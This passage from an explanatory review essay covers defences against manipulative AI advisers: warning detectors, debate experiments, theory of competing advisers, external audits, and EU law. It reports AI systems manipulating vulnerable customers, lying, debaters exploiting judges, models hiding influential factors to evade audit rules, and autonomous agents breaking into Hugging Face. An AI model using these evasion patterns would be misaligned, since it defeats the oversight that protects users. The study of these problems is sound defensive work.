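DISARM had the persuader's own plans, so its result is best read as an estimate of what a warning could achieve if detection were nearly perfect. The dog had less information, but it had a list of the exact tactics the chatbot would use. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) points out that looking for any kind of manipulation is much harder than checking for a known pattern. The warden's situation was the most realistic of the three, though most of its persuaders probably used tactics that any list would contain.

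Training a detector for the task makes it considerably more accurate. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studied replies that exploit a customer's vulnerability. A small model trained on labelled examples classified 79.3% of replies correctly when given only the reply, and 83.0% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training classified 52% to 62% correctly, and guessing would presumably give about 50%.

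The customer's message matters because the same reply can be harmless to one person and manipulative to another. "You deserve this" means little to someone buying shoes, but it could exploit a customer who has just mentioned her divorce and her debts. The study included 4,226 replies whose correct label depended on the customer's message. A detector that read only the reply did no better than chance on these, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time.

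Detection was weakest when the customer showed vulnerability, which is when users most need it. For the open models in the study, the detector ranked a manipulative reply above an innocent one in 79% to 89% of pairs when the customer showed vulnerability, compared with 91% to 94% when she did not. Perhaps an honest reply to someone in distress is also warm and personal, which would make it harder to tell from a manipulative one.

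### When false alarms cost more than they save

Like a general warning, a warning model can do more harm than good when most advisers are honest. Of the three experiments, only the one with the warden has the numbers to work out when. The warden prevented 35.0 manipulated decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and spoiled 8.6 good decisions in every 100 honest ones. If the two kinds of error are equally costly, it breaks even when

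share manipulative × 35.0 = (1 − share manipulative) × 8.6

share manipulative = 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) = 8.6 / 43.6 ≈ 20%

If fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative, users as a group would then decide better without the warden. But the errors are rarely equal. Handing a stranger every file on a computer is much worse than uploading one file by hand when folder access would have been fine. If a manipulated decision costs ten times as much as a spoiled one, the break-even share falls to

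8.6 / (10 × 35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 2.4%

In the simulations, wardens prevented 22.3 manipulated decisions and spoiled 14.8 good ones per 100 conversations, so the requirements are stricter.

| Cost of a manipulated decision compared with a spoiled one | Break-even share, human experiment | Break-even share, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 0.7% |

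The 8.6-point figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, assuming the groups were of equal size and honest assistants succeed about 80% of the time. If the true figure were 2 points, the first break-even share would fall from 20% to about 5%. If it were 18 points, the share would rise to about 34%. The calculation also counts every change of decision as harm, even when the person offered the coding assistant a single file.

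A bigger difficulty is that half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, so participants had good reason to listen to the warden. They rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5. In ordinary use, most alerts could be false even if the detector doesn't change. In the simulations, the warden sent high-risk notes a little more than twice as often about manipulative AIs as about honest ones. If the ratio is exactly two and one conversation in ten is manipulative, only 18% of the high-risk notes are correct:

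(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 18%

The barking dog has the same problem. In the group with dismissible warnings, its detector caught about 87% of the scripted tactics but also reacted to about 23% of the other messages. As a result, about a third of its alerts were for messages that weren't scripted to be manipulative, even though more than a third of all messages were. If only one message in 100 were manipulative, about 96% of its alerts would be false. *Unknown Unknowns* reports the same problem in tests on hidden intentions in AI systems, where even low false-alarm rates produced more false alarms than correct detections.

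People learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. That would reduce both the harm from false alarms and the protection that correct warnings provide. The break-even calculation leaves this out because it assumes that users keep responding as they did in the experiment.

Better detectors would reduce false alarms. In *SCRIPTMIND*, commercial models wrongly flagged 24% of legitimate calls on average, while a model trained for the task wrongly flagged 2%. But if one call in 100 is a scam, a detector that catches every scam and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate calls would be wrong in about two alerts out of three.

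Using wardens selectively would also help. Someone planning a holiday with an assistant that earns nothing from her choices probably has little to gain from one. A bank customer choosing among funds has much more to gain, because the adviser's operator may profit from a bad choice that could cost her thousands. This difference is clear before the conversation starts, without having to detect manipulation. A rule that switches the warden on whenever the operator earns more from one option than another would put it where manipulation is most likely, provided the operator has to disclose its fees.

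## AI systems that argue against each other

A warning model that has only the transcript can tell the bank customer that her adviser is pushing Fund C, but often can't tell her whether Fund C is a bad choice. A second AI system that argues for Fund A might be able to, because it can win her over only by giving her reasons to prefer Fund A. In the formal version of this idea, called debate, two equally capable AI systems are each assigned one of two opposing answers, and each system's only goal is to get a judge to pick its answer. They write opening arguments, read each other's and reply, and the judge picks an answer after a fixed number of rounds.

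Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. The models would be trained on the judge's verdicts, so they would learn to make whatever arguments win. This would produce honest models only if honest arguments win, so the proposal depends on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

Suppose Fund C's debater says, truthfully, that the fund beat Fund A by 8 percentage points in each of three years. A rule against false statements would allow this. Fund A's debater can reply that Fund C lost money in the other seven years. Fund C's debater must then concede the point or invent a reason why those years don't count, and its opponent can attack that reason.

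The claim isn't obviously true, though. Refuting a ten-word false statement can take a hundred words, and a judge who knows little about funds may still believe the statement afterward. Debate also may not bring out a fact that helps neither side. If the question is whether to buy Fund B or Fund C, neither debater gains by mentioning that Fund A is better than both.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while a judge asks it questions. The judge is in much the same position as a customer who talks only to the bank's adviser.

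### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. Judges rated a claim true or false, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again. They could question both the debaters and the consultant. The AI had reference sources to cite in both procedures, and the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

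The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after, from 448 sessions of each procedure.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's abstract gives figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

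Mainstream judges went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions in both debate and consultancy. But they went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The second debater helped by keeping people from abandoning correct answers, which is what the bank customer needs if she starts out preferring Fund A.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone with no opinion, who always reports 50% confidence, would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

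The study is a weaker test of whether debate overcomes prior beliefs than its design suggests. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so a person's general view of COVID-19 had little to do with whether they got these claims right. Also, only about 51 of the 68 judges seem to have taken part in debates, based on the averages, so the two procedures didn't have quite the same judges.

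The comparison with consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. Combining the reported subgroups, judges were correct in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for the falsehood. Consultancy matches debate's 70% when

share truthful × 84 + (1 − share truthful) × 37 = 70

share truthful = 33 / 47 ≈ 70%

If people responded as these judges did, they would do better with a single adviser than with a debate whenever the adviser argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time. An opposing debater, like a warning model, is therefore most useful when there is a particular reason to distrust the adviser. A debate always includes an argument for the wrong answer, which is a disadvantage when the original adviser was honest.

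### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on ten topics in science and technology, with ten questions on each. The researchers chose topics on which a general belief strongly affects how someone answers a specific question. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the judges began with the true general belief and half with the false one.

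Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, writing at most 100 words per turn. Unlike the debaters in the COVID-19 study, they had no special sources. The researchers analysed 507 human decisions, and each participant judged only one question. Some people decided alone, while others went on to discuss the debate in small groups. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by majority vote and by a vote weighted by confidence.

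| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
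| Debate, then weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

People who judged a debate alone gained 16.3 points, which is distinguishable from chance but probably overstates the benefit. That group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly by bad luck, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. The two discussion groups read the same kind of debate before they talked and gained 11.0 and 3.8 points from it. The average gain across all three groups is about 10 points.

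The evidence that debate beats consultancy is also weaker than it looks from accuracy rising with debate and falling slightly with consultancy. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, based on the 80 to 92 people per group that the percentages imply. The COVID-19 study has much more data and also favors debate, so debate probably does help people more than consultancy in which the consultant is wrong half the time.

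People who judged a different question after the debate did about as well as those who judged the question debated. For instance, after reading about American policy, they might judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Debate may therefore correct the underlying belief, although the first group's accuracy of 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing.

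### Voting and discussion

Discussing the debate with others added nothing measurable, while voting produced the most accurate decisions. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right 65% of the time:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

If each person is right only 48% of the time, the majority is right 47% of the time. A debate that raises individual accuracy by 12 points, from 48% to 60%, would therefore raise the majority's accuracy by about 18 points. This is close to what Carro and colleagues observed, so voting can produce the larger gain without people learning more from the debate, as long as their mistakes are fairly independent. Discussion could make their mistakes less independent.

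Confident judgements after a debate were also more often correct. In the groups that judged debates alone or discussed them with other people, 61.3% of all judgements were correct before any discussion, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. A bank could let confident customers proceed and send the rest to a human adviser, though nobody has tested such a rule.

### AI systems as judges

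The two studies reach different conclusions about AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched the human judges' demographic details and views on COVID-19. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Human judges scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%. Every kind of AI judge did better after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

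It's unclear why the personas helped. They did not make GPT-4o's judgments more like those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human judges on 67.9% of debates without personas and 66.1% with them.

Carro and colleagues found no such consistent benefit. They tested AI judges first with the models' existing beliefs, and then with instructions that gave half of the judges a true general belief and half a false one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate. An asterisk marks changes distinguishable from chance.

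| Judge | Own beliefs | Assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

All three small open models became less accurate after debate when they judged with their own beliefs. Gemma 3 4B did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the only AI judge tested with both procedures, debate did no better than consultancy.

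The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. For AI judges, the COVID-19 study compared debate with consultancy, and debate can do better than consultancy without improving on what the judge knew at the start. Carro and colleagues compared each judge before and after the debate, which is the more demanding test.

The debaters' sources probably matter more. In the COVID-19 study, the debaters could cite reference material, so they could tell the judge something new. In the other study, the larger models already answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly, and the debaters could draw only on their own training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits earlier experiments they describe, in which debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge but didn't consistently help without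 such a text.

The assigned beliefs also differed in strength. A persona that distrusts vaccines can still judge a claim about cloth masks correctly, but a judge told that supersonic aircraft never existed almost has to disobey its instructions to get the policy question right. Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs was right only 13% of the time before the debate. The judge's instructions also told it to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mixed results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions rather than how they weigh evidence.

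The papers' results for GPT-4o, the main AI judge in the COVID-19 study, conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With assigned beliefs, GPT-4o also gained 7 points from debate in the later study. I would therefore expect an AI judge to help the bank customer if the debaters had the fund's fact sheets and the judge didn't, but not if all three relied on the same general knowledge.

### Are wrong answers more persuasive?

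Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss each debate. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The gap was similar in panels of seven, where the rates for minority judges were 16.5% and 8.6%. Before the discussion, minority judges with the right answer had been slightly more confident on average than those with the wrong one.

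This is weak evidence against the claim that lies are hard to defend, because the judges were talking among themselves rather than debating to expose each other's errors. The judges with false beliefs may simply have followed their instructions more firmly. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. In those with seven judges, judges in the minority abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and the wrong one 27.8% of the time.

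The clearer finding is that judges tend to conform to the majority. In the uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time and accuracy fell. Discussion improved accuracy only in mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mixture of models may not explain all of the improvement. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

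Neither study trained its debaters to win, although the original proposal was about training. In 2026, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes, according to Carro and colleagues. An AI adviser that a company trained to make sales would have the same incentive to exploit customers' mistakes, so experiments with debaters that weren't trained to win may make debate look safer than it would be in use.

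### Advisers that compete for influence

Outside experiments, AI advisers have whatever goals their owners gave them, rather than being assigned to opposite sides. They try to influence the customer's choice, not win a debate. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* when a customer can still get good advice from several advisers, none of which shares her interests. Their model extends single-sender theory, in which one adviser can leave a customer no better off than if she had ignored it.

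They assume that a weighted average of the advisers' interests comes close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from choice a when the unknown facts are y, and let U₁ to U_k be the payoffs of the k advisers. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every choice and every set of facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

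The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the advisers' payoffs. The condition is that the user's payoff lies in this set, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε.

In an invented example with two advisers, the customer chooses between only two funds, A and C, each equally likely to be the better one. Her payoff is 60 from the better fund and 40 from the other. Both advisers care about her payoff, but the first also earns a fee worth 30 if she buys Fund A, and the second earns the same if she buys Fund C.

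| | A is better, she buys A | A is better, she buys C | C is better, she buys A | C is better, she buys C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Adviser with a fee on A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Adviser with a fee on C | 60 | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Average of the advisers | 75 | 55 | 55 | 75 |

Each adviser prefers its own fund whatever the facts. But the average of their payoffs is always 15 more than the customer's payoff, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

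Suppose neither adviser gives useful information and the customer always buys Fund A. She and the adviser with the fee on Fund C each get an average payoff of 50. If that adviser truthfully told her which fund was better, she would buy Fund C half the time, which would raise her payoff to 60 and the adviser's to 75. The adviser therefore has a reason to be honest. If she always bought Fund C instead, the other adviser would have the same reason.

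In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing its policy alone, so none can gain by switching to complete honesty. Honesty therefore can't raise the average of their payoffs. Since that average is the customer's payoff plus 15, honesty can't raise her payoff either, so she must already be doing as well as she would with an honest adviser. Collina and colleagues show that when the fit is imperfect, she loses at most 2ε compared with an adviser that fully shares her interests.

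The customer doesn't need to know the weights, and the fees don't have to be equal. If the fees were worth 30 on Fund A and 10 on Fund C, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 would add 7.5 to the payoff from each fund, and the result would still hold.

### When every adviser has the same bias

Suppose both advisers earn the fee of 30 on Fund C. Their payoffs are identical, so every weighted average of them still has the extra 30 on Fund C and nothing extra on Fund A. The best choice of constant leaves an error of 15. The theorem guarantees the customer only 60 − 2 × 15 = 30, less than the 50 she would get by choosing at random.

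A better proof would not remove this problem. If the customer buys Fund C when she is undecided, both advisers can recommend it every time and receive an average payoff of 80. Honest recommendations would lower that to 75, so neither adviser has a reason to change. Adding ten more advisers with the same fee would not help.

A shared bias can also arise when advisers earn fees on different products. Suppose there is a third option that earns nobody a fee, such as paying off a debt instead of investing. With fees of 30 on Fund A and Fund C, the smallest possible error is 7.5, so the customer could end up as much as 15 points below what honest advice would give her. Asking several sellers may protect her from buying the wrong fund, but it doesn't protect her from buying a fund when she should pay off the debt. Sycophancy is another likely shared bias, since many developers train their models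 on people's ratings.

If the advisers' errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, but a simple average may need many advisers. With payoffs between 0 and 1, three choices and ten possible sets of facts, Collina and colleagues' formula requires about 355 advisers to be 95% sure that their average is within 0.1 of the user's payoff. A weighted average can do better if the weights are well chosen. The team wrote 100 versions of a prompt asking GPT-4.1 mini to rate films, and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted average had a 71% lower squared error than the best single version, while the simple average had a higher error than that version.

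These tests show that mixtures can fit people's preferences better than single models. But the 100 advisers were one model with different instructions and no products to sell, so the tests don't show that real companies' interests satisfy the condition. The tests also measure average errors, whereas the theorem depends on the largest error over all choices and facts.

The theory assumes that the user understands how each adviser behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. People often don't, and Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. One version of the model assumes less. After an evaluation period, the user picks the adviser that gives her the best results on average and uses only that one. The same guarantee holds, because an adviser has influence only if it serves her better than the others do. Her employer or a consumer group could do the evaluation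 for her, but only if it can measure how well people's decisions turn out.

### Personalised advice for many users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different interests. An adviser can either follow a separate policy for each user, as a chatbot with user accounts and memory might, or follow the same policy for everyone.

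An example with two customers illustrates their main negative result. Ana and Ben each want to know which fund is best but will keep their money in cash if they learn nothing. The first adviser earns 1 if Ana picks the best fund and 3 if Ben stays in cash. The second earns 1 if Ben picks the best fund and 3 if Ana stays in cash. If each adviser must treat both customers alike, telling Ana the truth also informs Ben, so the first adviser gains 1 but loses 3. The second adviser faces the same tradeoff with the customers swapped, so both advisers stay silent and neither customer learns anything.

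With personalised policies, the first adviser can inform only Ana, and the second can inform only Ben. Both customers then learn the truth, and each adviser earns 1 instead of 3. More generally, if a user's interests are close to a mix of what the advisers want from her, she does nearly as well as she would with an adviser that shares her interests. This remains true when new users with other interests arrive, whereas a single new user can make advice worse for the others when everyone gets the same model.

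The protection may still be uneven. Collina and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of different groups, and found that mixtures of models matched some groups less well than others. When respondents were grouped by political ideology, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. If advisers' interests also matched some users' interests less well, the guarantee would be weaker for those users.

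In this theory, personalisation helps because users can't be fooled about an adviser's policy. But an adviser that knows about a customer's debts or divorce could use a separate policy to exploit her, and she couldn't compare her conversation with anyone else's. An auditor posing as a customer could also miss this, because the adviser might use a different policy with the auditor than with her.

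## Auditing the persuasive system from outside

A warning model reads one customer's conversation, while an auditor can hold hundreds of conversations with the adviser and change one detail at a time.

Suppose the auditor invents two kinds of customer with the same savings and the same questions, except that one kind mentions a recent divorce. If the adviser recommends Fund C to 15% of the ordinary customers and 30% of the divorced ones, no single conversation would reveal the difference, and the auditor would need about 120 conversations for each kind of customer to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

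An auditor may also be able to read the adviser's instructions, inspect the model's internals and impose fines, which in theory can make even a weak detector effective. But this depends on what the company lets the auditor see. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The incident didn't involve persuasion, but a bank could insist on similar terms.

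### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit. In each, the auditor trained a probe, a small neural network that checks the model. They varied how many queries the auditor could make, how large the probe was, and how much access it had to the model. With the least access, the probe received only the model's answer. More access added a measure of the model's confidence, and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation.

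In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the model's answers. How often an adviser recommends Fund C to divorced customers also depends only on its answers, so an auditor could probably measure it without seeing inside the model.

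That works only if the answers are genuine. Goyal and colleagues test whether they are with an audit they call "manipulation detection", where "manipulation" means deceiving the auditor, not the user. The auditor sends a query, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input. To make the fake plausible, the team chose the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A bank could similarly answer a question about a divorced customer with the recommendation for a married one.

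With only the answer, the probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a fake response above a genuine one. Adding the model's confidence raised the average score by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by another 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost. With all three added, the average was still only about 0.69, though this includes audits with very few queries.

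These models were tiny classifiers that took five numbers as input, so the scores may not apply to chatbots. The simulated developer handed over real hidden-layer values from the wrong input, and a developer that invented the values could be harder to catch. An auditor that poses as an ordinary customer avoids part of the problem, because the bank can't fake answers to queries it doesn't recognise as part of an audit.

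### Catching lies in different models

The third audit tested for lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt, just as an auditor would have to work without the bank's instructions if the bank refused to share them.

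| What the auditor had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

On average, access to one hidden layer was therefore worth more than thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

Access helped more with some models than with others. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. For Mistral, access to deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra transcripts could make up for layers the auditor couldn't see. A regulator that set rules after testing only Gemma might give Mistral's auditors too little access.

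The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For Meta's Llama, the score fell by 0.18 when the model lied by contradicting its earlier self-description. It fell by 0.49, to the level of guessing, when a potentially harmful context led the model to change its usual answer. For the second kind of lie, access to hidden layers made detection slightly worse.

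The probes may have learned to detect instructions to lie rather than lying in general. If so, they would be poor at catching an adviser that learned from sales records to favour Fund C. Even a perfect lie detector would miss an adviser that misleads with true facts. For now, comparing recommendations with the funds' actual figures looks like a better test for steering.

### Checks that follow the adviser's own account

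An auditor can ask the adviser which factors influenced a recommendation, then change one of them and see whether the recommendation changes. Each test takes several queries, so the auditor can't test every factor. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that starting with the factors the adviser calls important gives a strategic adviser a reason to hide factors, even though it seems a sensible way to choose what to test.

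In their model, the adviser reports an importance p between 0 and 1 for each factor. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The auditor estimates Δ from n tests and charges a penalty equal to the squared gap between the report and the estimate. For each factor the auditor checks, the expected penalty is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ) / n

A truthful report makes the first term zero. The second term comes from chance variation in a small number of tests, and it remains even when the adviser is honest.

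Suppose the fee on Fund C changes the recommendation half the time, and the auditor runs three tests. If the auditor checks the fee, the average penalty is 0.083 for an honest report of 0.5 and 0.333 for a report of 0. But if the chance of a check is proportional to the reported importance, the auditor never checks a factor reported as 0, so the system can hide the fee without penalty. If the auditor instead checks every factor with the same probability, the average penalty for hiding the fee is four times the penalty for reporting it honestly.

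Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly rational reporter would do, using influences measured in 4,000 records of real models answering questions. No language model chose the reports in this table.

| Rule for choosing checks | Factors reported truthfully | Hidden | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus for each reported factor checked | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
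| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row probably makes checks that follow the report look better than they are. In that row, 63.1% of factors were reported truthfully, the same share that was exaggerated in the second row. This suggests that those factors had no influence, so reporting zero for them was correct. If so, the calculated reporter hid every factor that did have an influence.

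The auditor can keep using targeted checks. When 10% of the checks were independent of the report and the total number of checks was unchanged, the calculated reporter was truthful about 98% of the time.

The 10% figure may be far too low when the auditor runs few tests per factor. Suppose two of five factors each change the answer half the time and the other three never do. By the paper's formula, with three tests per factor, honesty beats hiding everything only if more than about 45% of the checks are independent. With 30 tests per factor, that threshold falls to about 8%.

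The evidence from real models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. When a menu showed the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always hid factors under proportional checks and reported truthfully under independent ones. But they had been instructed to pick the highest reward shown, which required little strategic reasoning. When the models had only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, the models hid more factors under proportional checks, but the researchers treat this only as evidence of the direction of the effect. A model trained on its audit scores might still learn to hide factors without working out why this raises its scores.

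Models can also leave an important factor out of their explanations when they have nothing to gain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read about a job interview in which Helen did badly on the mathematics questions and John did well, and it concluded that John was good at mathematics. Changing the candidates' gender changed its answer, yet it gave identity an importance of zero. Checks limited to the factors it reported as important would not have tested gender. A bank's auditor should therefore test whether the fee matters even if the adviser never mentions it.

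Testing one factor at a time can also mislead an auditor. If the fee and a sales target would each be enough to make the adviser recommend Fund C, removing either one alone won't change the recommendation, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### When the receiver can check only some claims

A customer can do some auditing herself. She could look up Fund C's charges, but not whether the adviser sincerely thinks the fund suits her. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this problem with a game between two AI systems. The sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car with 12 or 24 attributes, half of which can be verified. The receiver makes a limited number of checks, incurring a penalty for each, and then estimates every attribute. The sender incurs a penalty for each claim it makes, and a heavy one if a check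 exposes a lie.

One experiment changed the rules for a single pair of models to isolate the effect of verification. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the sender and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was the receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated much more, and the receiver's estimates were the least accurate. When the receiver automatically learned the true value of everything the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were then the most accurate, so verification helped even though it encouraged omission.

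A receiver can defend itself against omission by treating silence as a bad sign. In theory, if proof is cheap and reliable, a seller who offers none probably has something to hide. But in the 24-attribute game, all the senders left out at least half of what mattered to them, and several receivers assumed roughly average values for the missing attributes. That assumption may have been reasonable, because each claim cost the sender money and a sender could have stayed silent just to save it.

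The price of checking had a large effect on which receivers did well. The table shows results from the 12-attribute game.

| Receiver | Accuracy of estimates | Cost of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

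Apart from rounding, each payoff is the accuracy minus a penalty for checks. Mahmud and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 mini as extremely poor at this kind of strategic reasoning, but its estimates were about as accurate as the other models'. Its payoff was lower because it checked too often. For a customer about to invest her retirement savings, a few unnecessary checks would be a minor drawback.

Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Kimi K2 fits this pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. Across the five models, average payoffs in the two roles were, if anything, slightly positively related, so the evidence for a general tradeoff is weak.

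Advice on what to check made Grok's checking more efficient. The team told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each attribute, and limited its spending on checks. In the 24-attribute game, this cut that spending by 18.7% and raised Grok's payoff by 6.5%, without making its estimates less accurate. In the smaller game, the payoff rose by only 0.8%. A consumer group could give people similar advice, such as looking up a fund's ten-year return first. But no people took part in this study, so it can't show whether they would follow such advice or benefit from it.

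### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, several conditions must all hold. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour, and the system must cause harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act also requires the harm to be significant.

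The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. It could therefore cover an adviser that learned from old sales records to push Fund C without being instructed to. Still, a company has some room to argue that the phrase "purposefully manipulative" excludes a technique nobody chose.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes much everyday steering. An AI adviser that uses false urgency to sell a slightly worse fund might cost each customer very little, while one that puts a customer's retirement savings into a terrible fund could cause significant harm. An auditor can compare customers' choices with and without the adviser's tactics to show that the tactics changed behaviour, but proving harm also requires evidence of what those choices cost them.

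Companies that build the most advanced models have a different set of duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to comply with parts of the Act. The code is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting. Companies that follow its safety chapter must always assess the potential for harmful manipulation, alongside risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must estimate how likely and severe each risk is and keep adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

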